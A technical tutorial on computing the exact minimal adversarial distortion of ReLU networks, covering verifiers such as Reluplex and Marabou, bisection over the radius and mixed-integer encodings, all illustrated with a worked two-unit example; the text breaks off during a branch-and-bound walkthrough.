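# Computing the exact minimal adversarial distortion of a ReLU network

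## The quantity to compute and what a complete verifier can decide

An adversarial example is an input that is close to an ordinary one but that a classifier labels differently. The standard illustration is a picture with a few faintly altered pixels, in which a person still sees the same digit or road sign but the classifier assigns a different label. The minimal adversarial distortion of an input, or its robustness radius, is the distance from that input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. If this distance is large, no attack can change the label with a small alteration.

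In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posed the search for adversarial examples as a distance minimization problem and solved it approximately (recounted in Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*). Proofs that a distance is the smallest possible came into use four years later. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess computed the largest tolerable perturbation by mixed-integer optimization (*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2017). Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a verification program to construct adversarial examples and prove that, up to a small tolerance, no closer ones exist (*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

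### Networks, margins and distances

The classifiers are feed-forward networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU maps a number t to max(0, t). Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies the ReLU to every entry, except that the last layer omits the ReLU. The last layer's outputs, one per label, are called logits, and the network's decision is the label with the largest logit. Most classifiers then convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, but softmax preserves their order, so the decision depends only on the logits.

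Write zₖ(x) for the logit of label k at the input x, and let s be the label that the network gives to the starting input x₀. The margin of s over another label k is the difference

mₖ(x) = zₛ(x) − zₖ(x).

The margin is positive at x₀ for every wrong label k. The decision stays the same at another point x as long as all these margins are positive there. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a network as robust over a region when the smallest margin anywhere in that region exceeds zero.

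Distance needs a norm, that is, a rule for turning the change δ = x − x₀ into a single number. Three are in common use:

- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, the total change over all coordinates
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), ordinary Euclidean length
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

The change (0.3, −0.4) has size 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L-infinity, so a minimal distortion is defined only for a specified norm.

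With a norm in hand, the targeted distortion for a wrong label k is

dₖ = inf { ‖x − x₀‖ : x is a valid input and zₖ(x) ≥ zⱼ(x) for every label j },

and the untargeted distortion is the smallest of these over all wrong labels, d = min dₖ. The infimum, inf, is the greatest number that no member of the set falls below. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, define the distance with an infimum too, and the choice has a practical side: some labels may never win anywhere, and the infimum of an empty set is infinity by convention, which is the right answer for a label that nobody can reach.

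When only the untargeted distance is needed, a weaker condition is enough. Troxell and colleagues solve one minimization per wrong label k and require only zₖ(x) ≥ zₛ(x), without constraining the other labels. For a single k, the result can be shorter than the true targeted distance, because another wrong label may have the top logit at the point found. The minimum over all k is still the correct untargeted distance, because that other label's targeted distance is no longer than the one just found.

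Papers also differ on which label counts as the original. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the label the network predicts, as the definition above does, while Xu and colleagues use the correct label. The two definitions agree unless the network misclassifies x₀, in which case using the correct label makes the distortion zero.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a point with a pixel at 1.2 is not a valid image. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) therefore restricts its search to the box of valid inputs. This removes candidates without adding any, so the minimal distortion can only increase or stay the same.

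The definition above uses ≥, so a point where zₖ equals zₛ already counts as adversarial. One reason is that an input has a label only if that label's score is strictly greater than all the others, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines it, so an input loses its original label at a tie. Another is that the logits are continuous, so the points satisfying zₖ ≥ zⱼ form a closed set, and a nonempty closed set contains a point nearest to x₀. The infimum is then a minimum. Under a strict inequality, adversarial points could get ever closer to the decision boundary without any of them being the nearest to x₀. Non-strict inequalities also suit linear constraint solvers, and the sample query in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), written in the field's standard language, uses one to compare two outputs.

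Not every paper uses this convention. Tjeng and colleagues write the condition with a strict inequality, so a tie still counts as safe. The two conventions usually give the same distance. They differ only where the margin touches zero without going below it nearby, which can happen because a ReLU network can be flat in places.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The running example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which may take any real values, and two ReLUs:

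a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 1)

b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Of the two labels, A has the constant logit 4 and B has the logit a + 2b. At the starting point (0, 0), a is 1 and b is 0, so B's logit is 1 and the network outputs A with a margin of 3. The quantity to compute is the L-infinity distance from (0, 0) to the nearest point where B's logit equals A's.

At the start, b contributes nothing and the margin is 3 − 2x₁ − x₂, so raising both inputs by t lowers it by 3t. Along this diagonal the input to b is 2t − 1, which turns positive at t = 1/2, when the margin has fallen from 3 to 1.5. From there the margin falls at a rate of 7 (3 from a and 4 from 2b), so it reaches zero at t = 1/2 + 1.5/7 = 5/7, or about 0.714. Extending the initial formula past t = 1/2 would predict a tie at t = 1, at the point (1, 1), which overstates the distance by 40 percent.

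The problem is hard because ReLUs switch on and off. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero, and its phase is whichever of the two applies. At an input of exactly zero, both phases apply and give the same output. Once every unit's phase is fixed, the network is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. These formulas hold only for inputs that produce the chosen phases. Those inputs satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per ReLU, and so form a convex region with flat sides. Jordan and colleagues prove that any two neighbouring regions meet in a face common to both, and that for almost all weights, crossing such a face flips exactly one ReLU.

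The nearest adversarial point within one region is then easy to find. For L-infinity, a linear program minimizes t while requiring that no coordinate move by more than t, that the phase inequalities hold, and that the margin be at most zero. The smallest result over all regions is the exact distance. In the example, the lines 2x₁ + x₂ = −1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1 divide the plane into four regions.

| ReLU phases | Logit of B | Condition for B to reach 4 | Nearest point | L-infinity distance |
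|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 | 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 5 | (5/7, 5/7) | 5/7 |
| Only a active | 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 | 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 | (2, −1) | 2 |
| Only b active | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 | (−4, 7) | 7 |
| Neither active | 0 | impossible | none | none |

With both units active, 4x₁ + 3x₂ must be at least 5. If neither input exceeds t, that sum is at most 7t, so t must be at least 5/7, and the point (5/7, 5/7) attains this bound. With only a active, b's inactivity requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and subtracting this from 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 gives x₁ ≥ 2. The shortcut went wrong here because its point (1, 1) satisfies the formula for "only a active" but lies outside the region where that formula holds. With only b active, a's inactivity requires 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, and the same subtraction gives x₁ ≤ −4 and x₂ ≥ 7. With neither unit active, B's logit is 0, short of the required 4. The minimal distortion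 is therefore 5/7, and proving it requires ruling out a smaller value in the other three cases.

Restricting the inputs to a valid range would change these numbers. If x₁ could not exceed 0.6, the condition 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 5 would require x₂ to be at least 13/15, and the distance would grow from 0.714 to about 0.867. If neither input could exceed 0.5, B's logit would be at most 2.5 and no adversarial example would exist at any distance.

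Four cases are easy to check, but the number of phase combinations can double with each added unit. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, count up to 2ⁿ linear problems for n ReLUs and prove that the general verification problem is NP-complete. Many practical instances are still manageable because a search close to x₀ need not consider every phase. Within L-infinity distance r of x₀, a's input ranges from 1 − 3r to 1 + 3r and b's from −1 − 2r to −1 + 2r. Up to r = 1/3, neither range crosses zero, so both phases are fixed and one linear formula covers the whole square. Beyond r = 1/3, a is unstable, meaning that the bounds on its input no longer confine it to one phase. Beyond r = 1/2, b is unstable too. Only unstable units need to be split into cases.

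### What an attack, an incomplete verifier and a complete verifier can establish

An attack searches for adversarial examples, usually by following the gradient. The fast gradient method takes a single step that changes every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that hurts the classification. From (0, 0), a step of size 1 lands on (1, 1), where B's logit is 6 and A's is 4. Running the network confirms this, so the minimal distortion is at most 1. Attacks can give only upper bounds like this one, and this attack does not reveal that a nearer example exists at distance 5/7. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) points out that an attack's failure to find an example does not imply that the network is safe.

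Incomplete verifiers give lower bounds. They replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If no output in the larger set changes the label, the network is safe. If one does, it may be an output the network cannot produce. A theorem of Weng and colleagues gives one such bound. The distance from x₀ to any adversarial example is at least the margin at x₀ divided by the margin's Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which the margin can fall per unit of distance. In the example, the margin is 3 and the greatest rate is 7, with both units active, so every point nearer than 3/7 is safe. Using the greatest rate within a ball around x₀ can give a slightly better bound, though the theorem caps it at the ball's radius. Within distance 1/2, unit b stays off and the rate is at most 3, so the bound is the smaller of 3/3 and 1/2, which is 1/2.

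Together with the attack, this shows that the distance is at least 1/2 and at most 1. Neither method can determine whether a radius of 0.6 is safe, although it is. The gap can be larger on real networks. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that their lower bounds were two to three times smaller than the exact distances on small networks, but took far less time to compute.

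Given enough time, a complete verifier decides whether there is a valid x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r at which some wrong label's logit is at least zₛ(x). It returns SAT (satisfiable) if such a point exists, and supplies the point. It returns UNSAT if no such point exists anywhere in the ball. Because the query describes a failure, SAT means the robustness check fails and UNSAT means it succeeds. The annual verification competition uses the same convention. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counts a property as proved when its specification is unsatisfiable.

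*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that "not robust" from a complete verifier guarantees an adversarial example within the radius, while the same answer from an incomplete verifier is inconclusive. Tjeng and colleagues observe, however, that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some queries open, though a longer run will settle more of them. Jordan and colleagues reserve the term "complete verifier" for an algorithm that computes the distance itself. A program that answers only yes or no can still be used to find the distance, because of a simple property of the queries.

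The verifier's answer is monotone in the radius. If it is UNSAT at radius r, it is also UNSAT at any smaller radius q, because every point within q of x₀ is also within r of it, and no point within r is an adversarial example. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a refinement of queries, in which shrinking the radius only tightens the constraints, so what was infeasible stays infeasible. Equivalently, SAT at one radius implies SAT at every larger one. This holds because each query covers the whole ball. It would fail if each query covered only the points at distance exactly r, since a network may change its label and then change it back farther out.

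As the radius grows from zero, the answer is UNSAT until the radius reaches the minimal distortion, and SAT from then on. In the example, every radius below 5/7 gives UNSAT, and 5/7 itself gives SAT because the tie at (5/7, 5/7) counts as adversarial. Each UNSAT answer raises the lower end of the bracket to the query radius. Each SAT answer lowers the upper end to the returned point's distance from the center of the ball, which is often less than the query radius because the point need not lie on the edge. A query at radius 1 might return (0.8, 0.8), and the minimal distortion is then at most 0.8.

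## Finding the distance by bisecting over the radius

As the radius grows, the verifier's answer changes from UNSAT to SAT only once, so bisection can find the radius where it changes. The search keeps an interval whose lower end is a radius proven safe and whose upper end is the distance to a known adversarial example. Each query tests the midpoint.

```
input: starting point x0, tolerance tol > 0

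best ← an adversarial example found by an attack
lo   ← 0
hi   ← distance(x0, best)

while hi − lo > tol:
    r ← (lo + hi) / 2
    answer, x ← verify(x0, r)
    if answer = UNSAT:
        lo ← r
    if answer = SAT:
        best ← x
        hi ← distance(x0, x)
    if answer = TIMEOUT:
        leave the loop

return lo, hi, best
```

The lower end, lo, can start at zero because no distance is negative. The upper end, hi, starts at the distance from x₀ to an example that the network misclassifies, as confirmed by running it. The minimal distortion then stays between lo and hi throughout the search. If the loop ends without a timeout, the point it returns is at most tol farther from x₀ than the nearest adversarial point.

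The search takes at most log₂(w/tol) queries, rounded up, where w is the starting width of the bracket. A SAT answer comes with a point no farther away than r, so either answer cuts the width at least in half. After k queries the width is at most w/2ᵏ, and the loop ends once the width is no greater than tol.

Carlini and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.001. In one of their experiments, with L-infinity distances on an ordinary digit classifier, the attack's examples lay 0.042 away on average. That is 42 times the tolerance, between 2⁵ and 2⁶, so a search from there needs 6 queries. In another, with L1 distances on a network trained to resist attacks, the average was 6.44, so a search needs 13 queries. The second search starts about 150 times as far away but needs only seven more queries. Making the tolerance ten times finer adds three or four. The number of queries does not determine the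 running time, since a single query can take exponentially long.

For the two-ReLU network, the fast gradient step finds an adversarial example at distance 1. The initial bracket is therefore 20 times as wide as the tolerance of 0.05, so five bisection queries are enough.

| Query radius | Answer | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | UNSAT | [0.5, 1] |
| 0.75 | SAT | [0.5, 0.75] |
| 0.625 | UNSAT | [0.625, 0.75] |
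| 0.6875 | UNSAT | [0.6875, 0.75] |
| 0.71875 | SAT | [0.6875, 0.71875] |

The last bracket is 0.03125 wide and contains the true value, 5/7 (about 0.7143). The table assumes that the solver returns a point on the edge of the ball for both SAT answers, so the upper end falls exactly to the query radius.

### How Reluplex settles one query

The first verifier used in this loop was Reluplex, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. An SMT solver decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. In a robustness query, the conditions are the network's equations, the limits that the ball places on each input, and an inequality requiring a wrong label to score higher than the correct one.

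Without the ReLUs, the constraints would all be linear, and the simplex method could decide whether they have a solution. Simplex assigns every variable a value that keeps the equations true, but temporarily allows values outside the variables' bounds. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of the non-basic ones. The method can change a non-basic variable directly and then recompute the basic ones. To correct a basic variable that is out of bounds, it first swaps that variable's role with a non-basic variable whose bounds leave room for the needed change, a step called a pivot. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable has such room, the constraints have no solution.

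Katz and colleagues extended this tolerance for temporary errors to the ReLUs in a solver called Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex". Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets the pair temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It first corrects variables that are out of bounds. Then it repairs a pair that violates the rule, either by setting the output to max(0, input) or by changing the input to match the output. A repair may push other variables out of bounds, and the solver then corrects those.

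Here is a possible run on the example at radius 0.75, where both inputs must stay between −0.75 and 0.75 and B's logit must reach 4.

| Step | x₁, x₂ | Input and output of a | Input and output of b | B's logit | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0 | Logit below 4 |
| Raise the logit through a's output | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | −1, 0 | 4 | a's pair disagrees |
| Raise a's input through x₁ | 1.5, 0 | 4, 4 | 0.5, 0 | 4 | x₁ too large |
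| Bring x₁, then x₂, within bounds | 0.75, 0.75 | 3.25, 4 | 0.5, 0 | 4 | Both pairs disagree |
| Lower a's output, with b's making up the difference | 0.75, 0.75 | 3.25, 3.25 | 0.5, 0.375 | 4 | b's pair disagrees |
| Raise b's output | 0.75, 0.75 | 3.25, 3.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.25 | None |

Every condition now holds, so the solver returns SAT with the counterexample (0.75, 0.75). It did not have to split the active and inactive phases into separate cases.

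To return UNSAT, Reluplex must rule out every point in the ball, and it relies heavily on bounds to do so. It uses the bounds on an equation's non-basic variables to compute bounds on the basic variable, then uses those in other equations. At radius 0.6875, the input to a is at most 3.0625 and the input to b at most 0.375, so B's logit is at most 3.0625 + 2 × 0.375 = 3.8125. The query requires at least 4, so Reluplex can return UNSAT without a pivot.

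Bounds can also fix a unit's phase. At radius 0.75, b's output is at most 0.5, so a must supply at least 3 of the required 4 and is therefore active. The output of a is at most 3.25, so b must output at least 0.375 and is active too. This example is unusually easy because the corner (r, r) of the square maximizes both units at once, which makes the bound on B's logit exact. In a larger network, different units usually reach their maxima at different inputs. Adding up those maxima then overstates the network's largest possible output, and bounds alone leave some phases undecided.

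When repairs and bounds do not suffice, Reluplex splits on a unit. One branch restricts the unit's input to be nonnegative, which makes the unit active, and the other restricts it to be at most zero. Reluplex returns UNSAT only if both branches lead to a contradiction. Splitting every unit at the start would bring back the 2ⁿ linear problems, so Katz and colleagues delay it. Their program splits on a pair only after five attempts to repair it, a threshold they chose by experiment. They tested it on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and often found that after splits on about 10 percent of the units, bound tightening fixed all the others. A tree of 30 successive splits can still have about a billion leaves, though this is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

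A contradiction may also come from a split earlier than the latest one. Suppose the solver is eight splits deep and finds incompatible bounds that follow from the fifth. It can then undo the eighth, seventh and sixth together, since no choice among them would have removed the contradiction. SAT and SMT solvers had long used this technique, called conflict analysis. In the method described below, a conflict found in one query also prunes the search in another.

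Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could produce a wrong answer near the threshold. A single false UNSAT would confine every later bisection query to the wrong half of the bracket.

### Where to start, and which labels to test

Carlini and colleagues started from an attack that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2017. The attack minimizes the distance plus a constant times a penalty. The penalty is how far the target label's logit falls below the largest other logit, or zero once the target's logit is the largest. They wanted the smallest starting distance they could get because each Reluplex call takes a lot of computation. By the query formula, though, halving the starting distance saves only one query. In the example, a perfect attack would start the bracket at 5/7 instead of 1 and reduce the number of queries from five to four.

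The lower end can start above zero if a fast incomplete verifier has already certified a radius. On a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 units, Weng and colleagues certified a radius of 0.0309 on average, while attacks found adversarial examples at 0.0806. Bisecting between these two figures to a tolerance of 0.001 would take six queries, compared with seven when starting from zero. In the example, the Lipschitz bound of 1/2 makes the first query unnecessary.

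The pseudocode sets hi to the returned counterexample's own distance rather than to r, as Elsaleh and colleagues also do. Suppose the query at 0.75 returned (5/7, 5/7), the nearest adversarial point. The bracket would become [0.5, 0.714], and the search would still need three UNSAT answers, at about 0.607, 0.661 and 0.688, to narrow it enough, for a total of five queries as before. The final point would be exactly right, but the search would only prove that its distance is within 0.027 of the minimum.

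With a candidate that good, the midpoint is a poor choice of radius. A query at hi − tol, here 0.664, would return UNSAT and end the search after three queries in total. But a SAT answer may lower hi by little more than tol, so this choice makes sense only when there is reason to think the candidate is nearly optimal.

Carlini and colleagues wanted a nearest example for each wrong digit, so they ran nine searches per image, each starting from an attack on that digit. At six queries per search, this takes 54 queries. If only the untargeted distance matters, all labels can share one upper end, hi. The search finishes the label with the nearest attack example first, then makes one query at hi − tol for each of the others. If the result is UNSAT, that label cannot improve on the current best by more than the tolerance and needs no search of its own. In the best case, the total falls to 6 + 8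 = 14 queries.

A single query can also cover every wrong label by comparing the original label's logit with the largest of the nine others. Carlini and colleagues point out that max(x, y) equals ReLU(x − y) + y, so a ReLU verifier can handle a maximum without modification. Taking eight of these maximums in sequence gives the largest of nine logits. The search then needs only six queries, but each contains eight more ReLUs that the solver may have to split.

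Sometimes the attack fails and gives no upper end. The usual remedy is to test a small radius and double it until the answer is SAT. In the example, radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give UNSAT and 0.8 gives SAT. Narrowing the bracket [0.4, 0.8] to a tolerance of 0.05 takes three more queries, for a total of seven. Unless the first radius gives SAT, doubling leaves a bracket no wider than its lower end, so ten halvings find the distance to within about one part in a thousand, whether it is large or tiny.

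If no adversarial example exists, doubling the radius would never stop without an upper limit. The range of valid inputs provides one. With pixels between 0 and 1, an L-infinity ball of radius 1 around any valid image contains every other valid image, so an UNSAT result at that radius proves that the distance is infinite.

### What remains after a timeout

A query that times out moves neither end of the bracket. The pseudocode above stops there, but Elsaleh and colleagues try other radii. After a timeout at the midpoint, their procedure tries the radius a quarter of the way up from the lower end, then a quarter of the way down from the upper end, then the corresponding eighths. For example, after a timeout at 0.75 in the bracket [0.5, 1], it would try 0.625 and then 0.875. Once a query gives a definite answer, the procedure moves an end of the bracket and returns to midpoints. Radii near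 the ends are reasonable to try because a smaller ball tends to leave fewer units unstable, and a larger one has more counterexamples for the solver to find.

If no further query returns an answer, the search ends with a bracket wider than the tolerance. Carlini and colleagues reported the last upper end in such cases. A real adversarial example exists within that distance, but there is no proof that the distance is nearly minimal. Averaging it with the results of finished searches mixes upper bounds with distances known to within the tolerance. Recording a timeout as SAT would be worse, because no adversarial example would then support the upper end.

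This happens when the same loop is run around an incomplete verifier. In the example, suppose the verifier is the Lipschitz test, which certifies a radius r if the starting margin, 3, exceeds r times the greatest rate at which the margin can fall within that radius. At 0.5 the rate is 3 and the test succeeds. Beyond 0.5 the rate is 7, and the test fails at 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.53125. The search ends with the narrow interval [0.5, 0.53125], which does not contain the true distance of 5/7, or about 0.714. The lower end is a valid lower bound, but the upper end is only the smallest radius tried at which the test failed. A finer tolerance would not bring the result any closer to 5/7.

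*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the loop in this way on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It tests classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, and perturbs the vector that represents one word. The search starts at a radius of 0.01, doubles it until verification fails, then halves the bracket a fixed number of times and returns the lower end. The verifiers enclose the network's possible outputs in linear bounds, so verification may fail even when no perturbation within the radius changes the classification.

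Their own comparison shows how much the result depends on the verifier. For six-layer models, optimizing the slopes of the linear bounds raised the largest verified radius to as much as 3.6 times what an earlier method had certified. The networks and sentences were the same, so in those cases the earlier figure was less than a third of the true distance. The optimization also took longer. On one of the two datasets, the average time for a six-layer model rose from about 11 seconds to 974. A verified radius is a valid guarantee and a fair way to compare verifiers, but it is a much weaker way to compare two networks, because one may merely be easier to bound tightly than the other.

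### Reusing work from one radius to the next

The queries in a bisection use the same network and input and differ only in radius, but solvers have usually started each one from scratch. When a verifier shows that a combination of ReLU phases is impossible under one query, Elsaleh and colleagues save that conflict and reuse it at smaller radii.

A conflict, like an UNSAT answer, stays valid at a smaller radius because the smaller ball contains no new points. It may not hold at a larger radius. In the example, no counterexample at radius 0.625 has both units active, since 4x₁ + 3x₂ reaches at most 4.375 there and must reach 5. At radius 0.75 it reaches 5.25, and all the counterexamples have both units active. A solver that reused the conflict from 0.625 at 0.75 would discard all of them and return a false UNSAT. The combination "a active, b inactive" has no counterexample closer than distance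 2, so once a query at 0.75 has refuted it, the queries at 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.71875 can all skip it.

Elsaleh and colleagues built this into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. A separate solver for Boolean problems stores the conflicts. Whenever Marabou has fixed some phases and propagated its bounds, it checks the phases fixed so far against the stored conflicts. If they contain a whole conflict, Marabou abandons the branch. If they contain all but one element of a conflict, the remaining unit must take the phase opposite to the one in the conflict. Given the conflict above, for example, fixing a as active forces b to be active.

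Shorter conflicts prune more. At radius 0.75, b's inactivity is a conflict on its own, because a can supply at most 3.25 of the required 4. But if the solver had fixed a first, it would record a conflict containing both decisions, since the program saves all its decisions without checking which ones were needed. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening these conflicts to future work.

The method was tested on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a tolerance of 0.001.

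| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per input | 315.6 s | 233.5 s |
| Inputs solved to the tolerance | 160 | 185 |

The average time fell by 26 percent, and 25 more inputs finished. This gain is worthwhile for an addition that doesn't change the verifier's own reasoning, but it is modest, with 815 of the 1,000 inputs still unsolved. An average search recorded 107.4 conflicts, and inherited conflicts led to only 8.2 abandoned branches or forced phases.

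The order of the queries probably accounts for much of this. An UNSAT query refutes every case and so collects conflicts over the whole search, but every later query has a larger radius, so none of those conflicts can be reused. Only conflicts from SAT and timed-out queries can be reused, and a SAT query stops at its first counterexample. The same researchers saw a larger gain in a different task, in which the verifier cuts an input region in half whenever it times out. Each half lies inside the old region, so every conflict remains valid, and the average time fell from 84.1 seconds to 43.9. The networks and properties were different, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

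Another approach keeps the search tree, which records the units the solver split and their order. Elsaleh and colleagues cite IVAN and related systems, which resume from an earlier tree after a change to the network. Doing the same after a change to the radius would be valid whether the radius grows or shrinks, because the leaves of a complete tree cover all phase combinations and the solver would reuse only the splits, checking each leaf again. A bisection could then reuse work from its UNSAT queries too. However, these systems were built for changes to the network, and how much work an old tree would save at a new radius has yet to be measured.

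### Critical epsilons for many inputs

Each distance describes the network around only one input. To describe a whole network, most studies fix a radius ε and report the share of inputs that are correctly classified and keep their label under every perturbation up to ε. Reporting a single radius can hide large differences between networks. Two networks may both score 60 percent at ε = 0.01, even though nearly all the inputs that pass fail by 0.011 in one network and keep their label up to 0.05 in the other.

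Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, compute a critical ε for each input, the largest perturbation that the network withstands at that input. This is the same as the minimal distortion, apart from the convention about ties at the boundary. The values over many inputs form the network's robustness distribution, which gives the share of inputs that are safe at any chosen radius.

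Networks trained on adversarial examples had significantly better distributions in most cases, on both training and test data. Most of those distributions were not log-normal. The logarithms of their critical values did not follow a bell curve, so a mean and a spread on the log scale would not summarize them adequately. Bosman, Münz and colleagues also separated the inputs by class and found significant differences between the digits in most of the MNIST classifiers they examined. An overall distribution can therefore make a network look safer than it is for some digits.

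Bisection must be repeated for each input, so a hundred inputs at six queries each require 600 calls to a complete verifier. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took a lot of computation for some networks trained on CIFAR (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), which limited how precisely they could determine the distributions.

Leaving out the inputs whose searches did not finish can make a network look less robust than it is. In the L-infinity experiment of Carlini and colleagues on an ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the searches that finished and 0.063 for all of them, evidently because searches finished more often when an adversarial example was close. It is safer to keep every bracket and draw two curves, one through the lower ends and one through the upper ends. An input with the bracket [0.01, 0.03] then counts as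 safe at 0.005, undecided at 0.02 and unsafe at 0.04.

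## Minimizing the norm directly in a mixed-integer program

Bisection guesses a radius and tests it. The alternative is to make the distance itself a variable and have a solver minimize it. For the L-infinity norm and one wrong label k, the full problem is:

```
minimize    t
subject to  −t ≤ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ ≤ t             for every input coordinate i
            x is a valid input
            v₁ = W₁x + c₁,    y₁ = max(0, v₁)
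            v₂ = W₂y₁ + c₂,   y₂ = max(0, v₂)
            ... and so on through the hidden layers
            z = Wy + c                     the logits, from the last y
            zₖ ≥ zₛ
```

Minimizing t makes it equal the largest change in any coordinate, as in the linear program for a single region. Using another norm changes the objective but not the network's equations.

Everything here is linear except the max(0, v) of the ReLUs. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can express that too, because it has a linear objective and linear constraints but restricts some variables to whole numbers. Several groups encoded ReLU networks this way in 2017 and 2018, and Tjeng and colleagues name Cheng and colleagues, Lomuscio and Maganti, Dutta and colleagues, and Fischetti and Jo. These programs differ mainly in the bounds they place on each unit's input, and those bounds largely determine how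 long the search takes.

### The big-M encoding of a ReLU

Let v be a unit's input and y its output, and suppose v lies between l and u for every point in the search region. If these bounds fix the unit's phase, y is simply v or 0. Only an unstable unit, with l below zero and u above it, needs a new variable p, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- y ≥ v
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ v − l(1 − p)
- y ≤ u·p

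With p = 1, the third constraint becomes y ≤ v, which together with the first gives y = v. The second then requires v to be nonnegative, and the fourth adds nothing because v never exceeds u. With p = 0, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the second gives y = 0. The first then requires v to be at most zero, and the third adds nothing because v is never below l. The constraints therefore allow exactly the two phases of a ReLU. The name "big-M" refers to the constants, here −l and u, which are large enough to make a constraint redundant in the phase where it should not apply.

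The bounds must be valid, but they need not be tight. Suppose a programmer sets l to −1 for a unit whose input can reach −3. With p = 0, the third constraint then requires v ≥ −1, so the program excludes every point where that input is below −1. If the nearest adversarial example is one of those points, the solver returns a distance that is too large, along with an apparent proof that it is minimal. Bounds that are too wide make the search longer but don't make the answer wrong. Troxell and colleagues use simple interval bounds and point out that these only set the constants, so the program still represents the network exactly.

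The reason is the relaxation, the easier problem that a solver gets by letting p take any value from 0 to 1. The last two constraints then combine into one, y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l). On a graph of output against input, the allowed points fill a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). At v = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to −lu/(u − l), a limit that grows as the bounds widen. The relaxation is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. It admits every true solution and some false ones, so its minimum is a lower bound on the distance.

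### Branch and bound on the two-ReLU network

The fast gradient attack found an adversarial example at (1, 1), so the nearest one lies in the box where both inputs are between −1 and 1. In that box, a's input 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 ranges from −2 to 4, and b's input x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from −3 to 1. Both units are unstable. With p as the 0/1 variable for a and q as the one for b, the program is:

```
minimize    t
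subject to  −t ≤ x₁ ≤ t,   −t ≤ x₂ ≤ t,   t ≤ 1
            a ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ + 1,   a ≥ 0
            a ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 + 2(1 − p),   a ≤ 4p
            b ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1,    b ≥ 0
            b ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 3(1 − q),    b ≤ q
            a + 2b ≥ 4
            p and q are 0 or 1
```

The solver begins with the relaxation of the whole problem, called the root relaxation. For a given t, the upper edges of both triangles are highest at the corner (t, t). At that corner, a can be at most 2t + 2 and b at most (t + 1)/2, so B's logit can be at most 3t + 3. This bound reaches 4 at t = 1/3, so no adversarial example is closer than 1/3. The point (1/3, 1/3) is not itself adversarial, because B's logit there is only 2 in the real network. The relaxation reaches 4 by setting a to 8/3 instead of 2 and b to 2/3 instead of 0, with p and q both at 2/3.

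To remove such false solutions, the solver splits the problem into two cases, q = 0 and q = 1. It solves the relaxation of each case and splits again where necessary.

| Case | Smallest t in the relaxation | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| b inactive | infeasible | 1/3 to 1 |
| b active | 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 |
| b active, a inactive | infeasible | 2/3 to 1 |
| Both active | 5/7 | 5/7 to 5/7 |

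If b is inactive, a must contribute all of the required 4. Within the box, this happens only at (1, 1), where b's input is 1 and b is therefore active, so this case has no solution. Without the box, it has a solution at distance 2, as the enumeration of the four regions showed, but the attack has already found a nearer point.

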